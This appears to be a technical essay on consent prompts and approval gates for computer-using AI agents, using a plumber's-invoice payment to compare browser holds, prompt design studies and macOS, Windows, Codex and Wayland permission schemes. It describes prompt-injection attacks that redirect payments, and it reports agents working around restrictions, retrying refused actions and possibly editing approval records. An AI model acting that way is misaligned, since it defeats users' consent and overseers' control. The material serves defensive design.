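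For a click, the gate therefore has to record the payee, account and amount as well as the coordinates, and compare them with the live page just before delivery. Chromium's tool interface has a place for such a check, which its comments describe as a test that the live page still matches the agent's last observation. The test runs immediately before the action, so the page can't change in between. If it fails, Chromium returns an error instead of acting. However, each tool can define its own test, and one that checked only the "Pay" button would miss the new payee. A separate check fails the action if the tab has moved to another site while the user was deciding, so an approval for the bank's site can't carry over to a different one.

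Outside the browser, the harness can compare pictures of the screen. Xu's method checks the area around the click, the whole screen and the list of open windows, which takes less than a tenth of a second. It stopped the click in all 180 trials with changes to the windows on the screen and raised no false alarms. But it missed almost every change to a web page's code that left the picture the same. A longer wait might cause false alarms, because a clock or an advertisement can change in 45 seconds. If the user gets a new prompt for every such change, the check causes approval fatigue. Comparing the payment details would avoid most of these prompts, but the harness has to read them reliably.

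Keeping the user out of the tab prevents them from changing the form by accident, but the bank's page can still reload. It may also prevent them from opening the payee's details to check the account number before answering.

### When nobody answers

The person may be away when the prompt appears. The gate can wait indefinitely, or it can refuse or allow the action after a time limit.

Refusal is the safest choice for a payment, although the plumber may get the money late. The harness can reduce the inconvenience by saving the details and telling the user that the request expired. The expired prompt has to disappear or stop working, so that a click on "Allow" an hour later doesn't send the money. Chromium also refuses by default. If no component is available to show a confirmation dialog for a new site, the browser doesn't let the agent go there.

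Letting the action proceed treats silence as consent. For the invoice, this would defeat the purpose of the gate, because an attacker would only need to trigger the request when the user was away. Proceeding is more defensible for actions the user can easily reverse, such as moving an email to another folder.

SemaClaw has a milder version in its scheduler for groups of agents. When a task exceeds its time limit, the scheduler counts it as finished, and the tasks that depend on it can start. Zhu and colleagues chose this so that one failure wouldn't block all the later work. The scheduler doesn't carry out the unapproved action. But unless its clock stops during an approval, a slow answer could let the next task begin, such as emailing the plumber that the money is on its way. The next agent receives the results of the earlier tasks, so it might notice that the payment never happened.

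An agent that waits indefinitely never treats silence as an answer. Chromium's task-tracking code measures how long a task waits but sets no deadline, although individual tools may have their own. During a long wait, however, the bank may sign the user out, and the agent's own session may end. SemaClaw has a 30-minute inactivity limit, but it counts any user interaction, including with the approval prompt, as activity so that a slow approval doesn't end the session. For the invoice, the best limit is probably a little shorter than the bank's sign-out period, after which the request should count as refused. Once the bank has signed the user out, an approval would be useless because the agent would have to sign in and fill out the form again.

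### Enforcing the hold outside the model

Google's guide shows two ways to make an agent wait. In the first, a sample instruction tells the model to stop before the final click, ask the user to confirm, and get the latest screen after the user does. In the second, a safety system can mark a proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. If confirmation is needed, the developer's program has to ask the user and withhold the action until the answer arrives.

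The developer still has to write the code that asks the user for confirmation. The sample function in the guide is a placeholder that prints an explanation of the risk and then returns "CONTINUE" without reading an answer. If a developer copied it unchanged, the confirmation step would approve everything, and the program would report that the user had acknowledged the risk.

A model may fail to wait even when no web page has misled it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that when its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A model could also work around an instruction to wait for the user. Chromium's hold works without the model's cooperation, because the browser rejects actions the model sends for a waiting task.

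Sometimes it's better to cancel the task than to wait for an answer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In the state machine, the task goes directly from acting to cancelled. That suits cases where the agent's behaviour is the problem, since a user's approval of one action wouldn't make the next one safe. The classifier can miss an attempt, though, so it can't replace a fixed rule that every payment must wait for the user's approval.

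The gate also has to remember a refusal, because an agent may try again, as agents often did in Hossen's tests. Blocking the "Pay" button isn't enough, because the agent might press Enter in the form instead, which often does the same thing. The gate has to recognise the same payment by its payee and amount. It must also keep its records where the agent can't change them. If they are in an ordinary file and the agent can run shell commands, it could change "waiting" to "approved" without touching the prompt.

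## What the prompt shows and how the answer is given

When an agent writes the text of its own consent prompt, the person approves a description and not the action. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing property consent integrity. The proposal, published in June 2026, sets four conditions for it:

- A trusted program outside the agent derives the prompt from the action itself and ignores the agent's account of it.
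- The prompt shows the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads stored passwords and whether it destroys anything for good. This applies even if the command hides those facts in encoded text.
- The agent can neither draw on the prompt nor answer it, so the prompt needs a trusted path.
- No other action can run under the same approval.

Weng took the idea from digital signatures and from hardware wallets, small devices that show a cryptocurrency payment on their own screen before signing it. A payment is easier to show clearly than a coding agent's action, because it is readable after a little decoding. The agent's action may reach the operating system as a command under several layers of encoding, or as a request to start a program that nobody has examined.

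No software can work out in advance what every program will do, so the second condition is an ideal. Weng's practical version requires the prompt to show every relevant fact that the analysis can reliably extract, and to put an "uninspectable" or high-risk label on anything the analysis can't classify. The prompt may state that an action couldn't be explained, but it must never make a dangerous action look safe.

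### From the command to the prompt

In Weng's design, a program called a mediator stands between the agent and the operating system and derives the prompt in several steps:

1. It intercepts the command and removes any padding.
2. It decodes the encoded parts, repeating this if there is another layer underneath.
3. If the command runs a local script, it reads the script as well.
4. It checks where the files came from. Running a file that the agent downloaded counts as running code from the network.
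5. It writes the prompt from the facts it has found. The agent's own explanation can appear too, but with a label marking it as untrusted.
6. After an approval, it runs the command only if the command's digest still matches.

The third step addresses a common problem, prompts that don't show what the user would be allowing. A prompt that shows only "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found such prompts in 31 of the 290 reports it examined.

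Weng built a prototype of the analysis, the prompt text and the digest check in about 500 lines of Python. Weng assumed the other two parts, a trusted path and a guarantee that every action passes through the mediator, and didn't run the prototype with a real agent. On 22 malicious commands written for the study, the prototype explained 17 and marked five as uninspectable. An approver who relied on the agent's description would have allowed all 22. But Weng wrote both the analyser and the commands, and advises readers to trust two tests on outside collections instead.

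The first collection, GTFOBins, is a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix tools. The prototype flagged 90.0 percent of its 1,330 commands. Most of the 133 it let through without a prompt only wrote to temporary folders, but 21 exposed gaps in the analysis, such as undetected ways to break out of a text editor. The second collection, tldr, has 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype would have interrupted the user for 95.9 percent of them, and it marked 87.0 percent as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on its list of trusted programs.

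According to Weng, a longer list of trusted programs means fewer prompts but gives attackers more programs to misuse. The prototype labeled about 60 percent of the harmful commands and 87 percent of the ordinary ones "uninspectable." The harmful and ordinary collections cover different tools, so the comparison is rough, but a person who saw the label would have little reason to refuse.

When the analysis succeeds, the source of the prompt's text makes a large difference, at least to automated approvers. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models on a request to email a report to the user's boss, in which a compromised agent had added a hidden copy to its own address. All 15 approved the request when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it when they saw a prompt derived from the email itself. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30 percent with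 the agent's descriptions and 98 percent with the derived prompts. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The paper has no data on people, and Weng leaves open whether people would understand an accurate prompt.

### The parts of a prompt

A prompt can describe a single action accurately and still leave out what the person needs to know. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks normal on its own because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable.

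The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
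| The same facts, with the combined effect in a short statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The short statement may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows is small enough to be chance. For the plumber's invoice, the equivalent statement would be that the account number comes from an emailed PDF. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

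A prompt also has to identify who is asking. The Windows elevation prompt does this through the program's publisher. Its background is gray for programs that belong to Windows or have a verified publisher, and yellow for programs that are unsigned or whose signature Windows doesn't trust. Gray doesn't show what the program will do. The colour depends on the file, so it is the same whether the user or an agent opened the installer. A prompt about an agent's action should therefore name the agent as well as the application or website it is using.

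Apple's interface for Siri focuses on the action and the object it affects. Applications declare their actions to the system in advance. According to Apple's *AppIntent* reference, the developer gives each action a title, a description and a summary with blanks for the details, such as "Order" followed by an album name. The system fills in the blanks from the conversation or asks the user.

Siri can then ask for confirmation before the application's code runs. Apple's *Secure your app* explains that every standard type of action has a built-in risk rating, which the system combines with the current circumstances. Deleting photos is high-risk. Siri may ask even before setting a timer, because an attacker could hide an instruction in the timer's label for the model to read later. Apple (2026) told developers in a separate talk that Siri may change a private calendar event without asking but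 request confirmation for one with other attendees. Siri can distinguish the two only if the application has declared the event as shared.

Developers can also request a confirmation themselves. Apple's documentation for *requestConfirmation()* tells them to call it before any work that might be destructive or unsafe. If the user cancels, the call produces an error, which stops the action unless the developer's code ignores it.

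The confirmation appears at the top of the screen in large type. Apple's *Design interactive snippets* (2025) advises against content taller than 340 points, because the user would have to scroll. A participant in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) warned that unnecessary detail could overwhelm people. A short prompt is also more secure, because one of the attacks Weng describes uses harmless text to push the dangerous part out of view. If the prompt is too long for the screen, the payee and the amount should stay visible while the rest scrolls.

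The prompt should also show whether the user can undo the action. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about both this and whether the action matched what they wanted. Showing only yes or no may not be enough. AppleInsider reports on a classification by Apple researchers in which a payment is usually irreversible without someone's help, while deleting a message might be reversible for only two minutes. The prompt for deleting a message would then need to show the time limit.

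The last parts of the prompt are how long the permission lasts and which answers the person can give. Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that some proposed systems copy the choices on phones, "Always", "Once" and "Never". These words are clear for access to a calendar but not for a payment. For a payment to a plumber, "Always" could cover all payments to that plumber, all payments of that amount or every payment the agent proposes, so the button's label would have to specify which.

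### When the action is only a click

Raw mouse and keyboard input is the hardest kind of input to describe. A prompt asking the user to approve "click at 812, 540" is accurate and may satisfy Weng's first condition, but nobody can judge a click from its coordinates. Individual keystrokes are just as hard to judge, because one digit of an account number means nothing alone. The gate has to determine what is under the pointer, or what the form will contain once the agent has finished typing.

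An accessibility label can identify the element as a button called "Pay", but the application or web page supplies the label, so it can be wrong. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) tested a page whose "Save draft" button sent a $5,000 transfer. The payee and amount were in hidden form fields. A prompt based on the label would ask the user to approve saving a draft.

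Their browser instead builds the prompt from the form that the click would submit. It reads the destination, recipient and amount, and checks whether the user mentioned them. It recognises a submission from the type of form or button and ignores the wording on the screen. This works for agents that choose from a list of page elements, but an agent that sends only coordinates would first need a reliable way to match the click to an element. The browser finds the payee partly by looking for field names such as "iban" or "payee", so the prompt could be incomplete if a page uses other names or sends the payment through a script.

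In tests with several models, attacks succeeded in 78 percent of trials without a prompt, in 72 percent with a prompt based on the page's labels, and in none with the new prompt. However, a program simulated the user and refused every action that the new prompt marked as high-risk, so the result shows that the prompt marked the attacks, but not that people would refuse them.

The study also reports that the new prompt never blocked a legitimate task, but in those tasks the user had named the recipient and amount, or the form had no outside recipient. As with Hossen's server check, a request such as "Pay the plumber's invoice" would fail even if the invoice were genuine, because the browser would mark the payment as high-risk and the simulated user would refuse it.

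Actions that an application declares, as with Siri, already have readable names. Declarations can also describe unusual parts of the screen. In Apple's example, a music application draws the notes of a song on a custom canvas, and the developer can attach the song to the canvas so that Siri gets more information than the pixels alone. Without such a declaration, a consent prompt for a click on the canvas may be able to show only the coordinates and a picture.

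A declared action can still mislead the user, because the developer writes its description and the model fills in the details. Apple's sample code includes a tool described as "Posts a message to the public feed." The tool also fetches other people's posts, which could contain injected instructions. A prompt built from the description would show the message but not the incoming text. The model may also fill in the wrong details. Apple warns that an attacker could redirect a message meant for the user's mother. The user can notice this only if the prompt shows the recipient.

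### Controls on the answer

Irshad and colleagues make "Deny" the default button and the most prominent choice. If the user presses Enter by accident, this blocks a payment they wanted, which is annoying but easy to correct. With "Allow" as the default, the same keystroke could send $480 to a criminal.

A prompt can also ignore clicks for a short time after it appears. Browsers do this with some permission prompts, usually for a second or less. The delay keeps a person who is already clicking from answering by accident when the prompt opens under the pointer. A malicious page can cause such an accident, for example by asking for a double click and opening the prompt between the two clicks. To be reliable, the delay should restart if the prompt moves or if a window that covered it disappears.

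For an agent's prompt, the delay would also catch input that the harness sent just before the hold began. It wouldn't stop an agent that can reach the buttons, because the agent could wait a second and then click. The delay is also too short for people to read the prompt. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds even with the shortest prompt.

For sensitive decisions, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking for authentication instead of a yes or no. Organisations can set the Windows elevation prompt to ask administrators for a password instead of a simple "Yes". In Apple's older guideline *Custom intents*, Siri asks people to authenticate before completing an order because it involves money. Apple's newer interface lets developers require an unlocked device for an action. This stops a stranger who picks up a locked phone, but it adds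 no check if the owner has already unlocked it for the agent.

Approving a prompt with a fingerprint doesn't guarantee that its text was accurate. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey, a login key that a phone can unlock with a fingerprint, signs a message without displaying it, so the user sees whatever the page shows. European payment rules address this by requiring the payer to see the amount and payee during authentication. In the paper's tests, which used simulated approvers, moving the approval to a second device brought no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the same computer.

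Sometimes the user's best answer is to correct the action. In Apple's example of a coffee order, the user can change the number of espresso shots in the confirmation before pressing "Order". The same option would help if the plumber's invoice had the right payee but the wrong amount. The gate would then have to check the page against the corrected amount.

### Two prompts for the invoice

Both of these prompts are illustrations. The first takes its text from the agent:

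```
ILLUSTRATION: A POOR PROMPT

Your assistant needs permission to continue.
"I'm finishing the plumber's invoice, as you asked."

Buttons:  Allow (default)  |  Always allow  |  Not now
```

The user can't see the amount or the account, and "Always allow" has no stated limit. The agent's sentence would be the same for a genuine invoice and a forged one. A better prompt takes its details from the payment:

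```
ILLUSTRATION: A BETTER PROMPT

Pay $480.00 to J. Marsh?

To account:    ending 4471, same as your payment in May 2025
Source:        account and amount come from an emailed PDF
Requested by:  your desktop agent, on your bank's website
You asked:     "Pay the plumber's invoice"
Undo:          you can't cancel this yourself once it is sent
This answer:   covers one payment and expires at 14:35

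Buttons:  Don't pay (default)  |  Change details  |  Pay $480
To pay, confirm with your fingerprint.
```

The comparison with last year's payment may be the most useful line, because few people remember the last four digits of a plumber's account. If the invoice were forged, the line would show a new account number and a warning that the 2025 payment went to the account ending in 4471. The gate would have to get this history from the bank, not from the agent's summary. If there were no earlier payment, the prompt should show that there was none, since users could mistake a missing line for a successful check.

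## Consent per application: macOS and Windows

Operating systems usually have the user approve an application's general access rather than a specific action, such as paying J. Marsh $480. On a Mac, the user decides whether a named application may control other applications, and that permission lasts until someone withdraws it.

### How a Mac records and checks a grant

macOS handles these permissions through a system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which has existed in its present form since 2018. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains that it applies its own rules to each application, on top of the ordinary permissions attached to files. When a newly installed agent first tries to operate the Mac through the Accessibility interface, the process has traditionally gone like this:

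1. macOS shows an alert that names the application. The buttons are "Open System Settings" and "Deny", so nobody can grant the permission from the alert itself.
2. The user opens System Settings and turns on the switch for that application under Privacy & Security, as Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* describes.
3. macOS records the answer in the TCC database.
4. When the application tries to read or operate another application's windows, macOS checks for a grant. The application can also check its own status by calling a function named AXIsProcessTrusted.
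5. If the user later turns the switch off, the application loses the permission.

Users have to grant the permission in System Settings, which makes accidental approval unlikely. An agent without the permission can't turn on the switch itself, because doing so requires that permission. An agent that already has control of the Mac could try to turn on the switches for other programs, and then the main obstacle is a password.

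The database, like a gate's own records, has to be out of the agent's reach. Before macOS 27, an attacker's program with Full Disk Access, the permission to read nearly all of the user's files, could change the user's privacy settings by editing the database. macOS 27 moved the user's database to a protected location. A commenter quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* called this "a great move".

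TCC traces each program back to the application responsible for it, so the program that sends the clicks may not be the one that holds the grant. A helper program normally uses the permissions of its parent application, and a command typed in Terminal uses Terminal's. If a user once let Terminal control the Mac for a harmless script, an agent started from Terminal may be able to control it too, without a new prompt. System Settings would list the grant under Terminal and not show the agent. Scripts that an agent writes and runs would likewise normally use the permissions of the agent's application.

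The permission records on macOS are also not always reliable. The Mac developer Michael Tsai gets support requests from customers who have added an application to the Full Disk Access list and then can't find it there. An undocumented Terminal command sometimes fixes this, according to Tsai's *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026). When it doesn't, the user may have to turn off one of the Mac's core protections to repair the permissions database, and then grant all permissions again for every application.

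### What one grant covers

In macOS 27.2, a single switch let an application send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other application. Hackett (2026) quotes Apple's list of these permissions, which ends with "and more", in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*.

To pay the plumber's invoice, the agent needs to read one email, open one PDF and use one bank website. The switch gives it access to every application on the Mac, and that access does not expire. If a user turned the switch on in March so the agent could rename some photos, macOS would not show a prompt in May when the agent clicks "Pay".

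Some developers need far less access than the switch grants. One company told Apple that its monitoring program uses the Accessibility interface only to read the title of the frontmost window. The program has to request the same permission as an agent that operates the whole computer, so users can't tell from the request how much access a program needs.

### The changes of 2026

Apple renamed the Accessibility permission "Device Control and Data Access" in the summer of 2026, while testing macOS 27. Company administrators had noticed by August 13, when dmccluskey asked in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5* (2026) how to manage the new dialogs. Apple released macOS 27 on September 14 (iClarified, *Apple Officially Releases macOS 27 Golden Gate*, 2026).

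In early October, Apple announced that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. It warned developers that some of them were using the permission in ways that could expose files, messages and browsing history without users understanding the risk, and that more capable and autonomous AI agents would make this worse. Apple did not say when the controls would arrive or how they would work (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*).

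The design arrived on November 16 with the second beta of macOS 27.3, and it covered control of other applications as well as files. Apple split "Device Control and Data Access" into two settings:

| macOS version | Setting | What the user can grant |
|---|---|---|
| 26 and earlier | Accessibility | Control of any application |
| 27.0 to 27.2 | Device Control and Data Access | Control of any application, with the data this exposes |
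| 27.3 | Accessibility | The same kind of control, intended for assistive software |
| 27.3 | System & App Protection Override | Control of selected applications, or of the whole Mac |

To add an AI agent under System & App Protection Override on macOS, the user clicks a plus button and selects the agent. "Choose Apps" then lets the user pick the applications the agent may control, for example Mail but not Messages. "Override System Protections" instead opens a large dialog with a red "OK" button for each power the agent would receive. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's list of these powers, which includes "Browse As You on Websites" and "Monitor Everything You Do". Full Disk Access has a similar dialog, where the final button doesn't work until the user has clicked every "OK", and macOS then asks for a password.

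Granting wide access now takes much more effort than before, and the dialogs describe the consequences in plain language. Gruber (2026), in *MacOS 27.3’s Live Activity Indicator for ‘System & App Protection Override’*, thinks the new dialogs succeed because the old ones "looked so banal". People who already understand what they are granting also have to click through them, which Gruber considers unavoidable if everyone else is to be protected.

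"Choose Apps" would help only partly with the invoice. The user could select Mail, Preview and Safari, which would keep the agent from opening Messages or the photo library. But macOS would give the agent access to Safari as a whole, so the setting would not prevent a risky click on the bank's page or any other site where the user is signed in.

Selecting an application may also let the agent use that application's permissions. Tsai notes that an application with the override can reach some protected data indirectly by controlling other programs. If the user selects Terminal, for instance, the agent could type commands that run with Terminal's permissions, including Full Disk Access if Terminal has it.

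Version 27.3 also lets users require an application to request permission every time it needs access. Each grant then lasts a much shorter time, but the user still decides only whether the agent may have access.

The largest gap is that permissions users granted earlier remain in effect. Gruber attributes the redesign to Apple's belief that many people gave agents full access without understanding how much they were allowing. Those people won't see the new dialogs for the agents they already have, and would have to reduce the access themselves in System Settings.

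Developers had other complaints. In the second beta, an application couldn't tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had selected, so it had to explain the steps to the user itself. Tsai also found the wording confusing, because another settings page, Automation, uses "control" for something different. Peter Steinberger, a developer whom Tsai quotes, had wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work on a Mac "without constant babysitting". He complained that even a Mac with no data to protect couldn't build iPhone applications unattended.

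Apple addressed the file-access part of this before the release. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, reported on December 4 that a feature called Private Folders lets an application request access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk.

macOS 27.3 was close to release in early December. The third public beta appeared on December 1, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases Third Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More*. Apple gave developers the release candidate on December 7, and MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026) explained that this version would go to the public if no more bugs turned up.

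### The exemption for assistive software

Under the new scheme, the Accessibility setting is for screen readers, voice control and similar tools. Their developers can request an entitlement, a permission built into an application's signature, so that new users get the simple yes-or-no choice from before 27.3. Developers of backup programs can request one for Full Disk Access. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that known applications keep the old behaviour for now, even without an entitlement. Apple has promised more details.

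The entitlement deals with the same problem as UIAccess on Windows, but developers have to request it, which lets Apple consider what a program is for. A lot depends on how strictly Apple does this. Tsai noticed that the Accessibility page still says applications listed there can "control apps as if they were you", so the exempt programs are as powerful as before. Companies that sell agents would have a reason to describe them as assistive, and for some disabled users that description would be true.

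### The menu bar indicator

When an application uses System & App Protection Override, a blue indicator appears in the menu bar with the number of applications involved. Clicking it shows which protected abilities each application has used and when. The indicator can alert a user that an agent is at work or help establish afterwards what it did, but it doesn't pause the agent, which is already acting by the time the number changes.

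Testers disliked the indicator almost immediately. Pogorelec collected complaints from Reddit that it appeared whenever an application used its control permission and could not be dismissed. One tester accepted the need for warnings but found them "super annoying" for window managers, which arrange windows on the screen and so use the permission all day.

Gruber had ten such applications on a review machine, one of the new MacBook Pros, which show the indicator in the middle of the menu bar. The indicator never went away, and only its number changed. The article's summary is "If everything gets a warning, nothing gets a warning." That seems right for this group of users. If an agent starts clicking on Gruber's Mac, the only visible difference may be that the number changes from 10 to 11. Someone who runs no window manager would see a new indicator appear, which is much easier to notice.

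During the beta, users could hide the indicator with a Terminal command. The release candidate blocks that method but adds a "Live Activities" switch for each application, which requires an administrator's password to change. The switch has some awkward consequences:

- The indicator disappears only if the user has turned the switch off for every application currently using the permission.
- If four silenced applications are running and a fifth one triggers the indicator, it shows a 5, and nothing in the list identifies the one responsible.
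- When all of the active applications are silenced, a plainer menu bar item takes the indicator's place, and the user can't remove it.
- An application stays in the list for a while after it stops using the permission. Gruber guesses about an hour.

The last of these is useful for agents because a user who was away from the desk can still see that something happened. The count is less well designed. It would be more informative if it left out applications the user had silenced, because a new agent would then stand out from the utilities that run all day.

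### When an employer answers for the employee

Until macOS 27, a company could grant an application the Accessibility permission, which lets it control the computer, without prompting the user. Administrators did this by sending each managed Mac a configuration profile that named the application. Apple deprecated this method in macOS 26.2, and its documentation lists it as removed in 27.0.

Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, published before the release, describes the replacement. The administrator lists the permissions an application needs, and when the employee first opens it, macOS shows one prompt for all of them. The prompt includes the names of the organisation and the application, and the employer's reason. "Allow" is the default button. If the employee selects "Not Now", macOS uses the ordinary prompts instead, one for each permission.

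Apple presents the default as a way to guide people to "the right choice". Irshad and colleagues did the reverse in their payment prompt, which had a cautious default. An employee who sees the employer's name above Apple's default may not feel free to refuse. Still, the employee learns that the program exists and what it can do, and a company can no longer use a silent profile to give an agent control of someone's Mac.

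Security companies objected in a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*. One vendor asked how a company could require a security program on its own computers if employees could decline the permission it needed. Another said that its program runs in the background with no window, so employees never open it and there is no obvious place to show a prompt. Administrators in a related thread, *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, complained that users could now switch off security tools at any time and that companies would have to write their own scripts to detect it.

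Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, replied that the change was deliberate. Quinn wrote of the user's ability to turn the permission off, "We really want the user to be in control here," and told anyone who wanted the old behaviour back to file a formal request.

Both sides have a point, because the permission serves such different purposes. A program that detects data theft is not much use if the thief can turn it off. But software with this permission can also read and operate everything on an employee's screen, including their messages and accounts. A separate permission to read window titles would meet at least the monitoring company's needs without letting its software click.

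What macOS actually did with the old profiles changed from one test version to the next:

- In early betas, macOS dropped the Accessibility entry from the profile altogether.
- In beta 5, one company found that the profile looked valid but macOS ignored the entry. An administrator checking the Mac would have believed the permission was active.
- Another company tried beta 5 on a freshly erased Mac, and the profile worked. When the testers turned the permission off and on again, AXIsProcessTrusted reported that the program had permission, but its attempts to use the interface failed.
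- After beta 6, a tester found that profiles worked and that the switch turned the permission off and on correctly. For a command-line program, however, the switch was locked, so the user couldn't revoke the grant. The tester suspected a bug.

Quinn confirmed that beta 5 had significantly changed this area and that beta 6 had fixed important bugs, with more still to fix. The beta 6 result conflicts with Apple's documentation, which describes the ability as removed. On September 15, the day after the release, an administrator in dmccluskey's thread suspected that Accessibility settings in existing profiles no longer applied.

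The replacement had problems too. In *AppSettings DDM is not working as expected to enable the accessibility permission*, a tester describes clicking "Allow" on the employer's prompt and then still getting the ordinary alert, which offers System Settings or "Deny". An employee in that position has to consent to the same thing twice. The second prompt also makes it look as though the first answer didn't count, which may encourage people to click until the prompts stop.

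### The Windows agent workspace

Windows has no switch like Apple's for ordinary desktop programs, which can control other programs at the same integrity level without one. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing agent workspaces, which are separate sessions where an agent works under its own user account.

Microsoft's support page on these experimental features described the workspace as a contained space where an agent can use applications in the background while the person keeps working. The feature was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and this enabled it for everyone who used the computer.

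The separate account lets Windows apply its existing access rules to the agent. Windows can distinguish the agent's files and processes from the user's, which is difficult when a harness runs in the user's own account. By default, the agent could use applications installed for all users. To keep the agent out of an application, the user could install that application for a single account instead.

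The personal folders caused the most trouble. In November 2025, critics objected that turning the feature on would open six of them to agents: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Microsoft's page about the feature added to the concern by warning that prompt injection could lead an agent to steal data or install malware. In December, Microsoft revised the page to say that an agent must ask before using these folders. For each agent, the user could always allow access, have it ask every time, or never allow access. The choice covered all six folders together, so a user who wanted an agent to read one PDF in Downloads also had to give it access to the other five folders.

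A Mac user who selects Safari lets the agent use a browser that is already signed in to the bank. An agent in a Windows workspace would instead start from its own account, where the user's browser sessions normally aren't available, so it couldn't reach the "Pay" button until someone signed in to the bank there. That is a real barrier to an agent straying into the user's accounts. But once the user has signed in for it, the folder permissions don't affect where the $480 goes.

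### Approvals inside the agent program

An agent program can keep its own list of permitted applications in addition to the operating system's. To use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with other applications on a Mac, the user first grants it two macOS permissions, Screen Recording to see those applications and Accessibility to click and type in them. According to OpenAI, Codex then asks the user before it uses each application. The user can select "Always allow" to skip the question in future, and can remove applications from the always-allowed list in Codex's settings.

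In the invoice example, Codex would ask about the mail program, the PDF reader and the browser when the task needs each one. These questions are easier to judge than the one from macOS because the user knows what the agent is working on. A request to use the photo library while paying a plumber, for example, would look odd. Codex may also ask before "sensitive or disruptive actions". Without such a question, a user who had selected "Always allow" for the browser could stop the payment only by watching. OpenAI advises users to stay present for anything involving payments.

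Codex's approvals, like other checks in the harness, could be bypassed if an attacker took over the program. On a Mac running 27.2, the macOS permission would then still let the program control every application. With "Choose Apps" in 27.3, macOS would enforce its own list, and Codex could use only the applications on both lists. The user would have to maintain two lists, but a fault in Codex could no longer give it control of every application.

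OpenAI also blocks some actions regardless of approval. Codex can't operate terminal applications or its own window, because that could let it get around its security rules. It can't authenticate as an administrator or approve security and privacy prompts either. These limits stop an agent that controls the Mac from granting itself more control, although here too the agent program imposes them.

An optional feature called locked use lets Codex work after the Mac's screen has locked, at the request of a user on another device. Codex installs a component that takes part in unlocking the Mac. When a task needs an application, Codex briefly unlocks the Mac, covers every display and blocks local use. If it detects local keyboard or mouse input, it locks the Mac again and stops unlocking it automatically until the user unlocks it by hand. This protects the Mac from a stranger who sits down at it,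 but nobody at the desk can see what the agent is clicking. The prompt to confirm a payment would therefore need to appear on the user's other device, with the payee and the amount.

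## Consent per session: Linux desktops and task permissions

On a Linux desktop that uses Wayland, an agent normally has to request a session before it can send its first click. A session is a single connection that eventually ends, so approving one should grant less access than turning on the macOS switch, which stays on until someone turns it off. The difference depends on how long the session lasts and whether the program can reopen it without asking.

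### Why X11 had no prompt

X11, the long-standing version of the X window system, lets any program a user runs send input to any other. Kerrisk (2012), in *XDC2012*, reported a talk in which the security engineers Martin Peres and Timothée Ravier explained that X11 isolates users from each other, but not the programs of a single user. Once a program presents a secret called the "magic cookie", it has full access to the input and output of the user's other programs. An agent on such a desktop could click "Pay" in the browser without triggering a consent prompt.

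An old X11 extension can divide programs into two groups and keep untrusted programs away from trusted ones. Two untrusted programs can still spy on each other, according to a passage quoted by OSnews. The extension is a poor fit for agents because an untrusted agent couldn't operate a trusted browser at all, and if both were in the same group, nothing would limit what the agent did in the browser.

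In Wayland, the compositor decides which program receives each event. At the time of the 2012 talk, Wayland had no virtual keyboards, so ordinary programs couldn't forge input. This was secure, but it broke remote control and automation tools such as xdotool, a command-line program that types and clicks. The RemoteDesktop portal restored these abilities for programs that first get the user's consent through a prompt.

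### From the request to the first click

The portal's name comes from remote-control software, but a local agent can use it too. Flatpak's *Remote Desktop*, the portal's reference documentation, specifies the calls. For an agent that is about to pay the plumber's invoice, they would go like this:

1. The harness calls CreateSession and receives a handle that identifies the new session. It can't send any input yet.
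2. It calls SelectDevices to request a keyboard, a pointer, a touchscreen or a combination. If it doesn't specify any, the request covers all of them. A separate call adds screen content, which the agent needs for its screenshots.
3. It calls Start. The desktop typically shows a dialog in which the user selects what to share.
4. The portal returns the answer, including a list of the devices the user selected.
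5. The harness calls ConnectToEIS, which it may do only after Start and only once per session. It receives an open connection to the compositor, and libei carries the agent's clicks over it.

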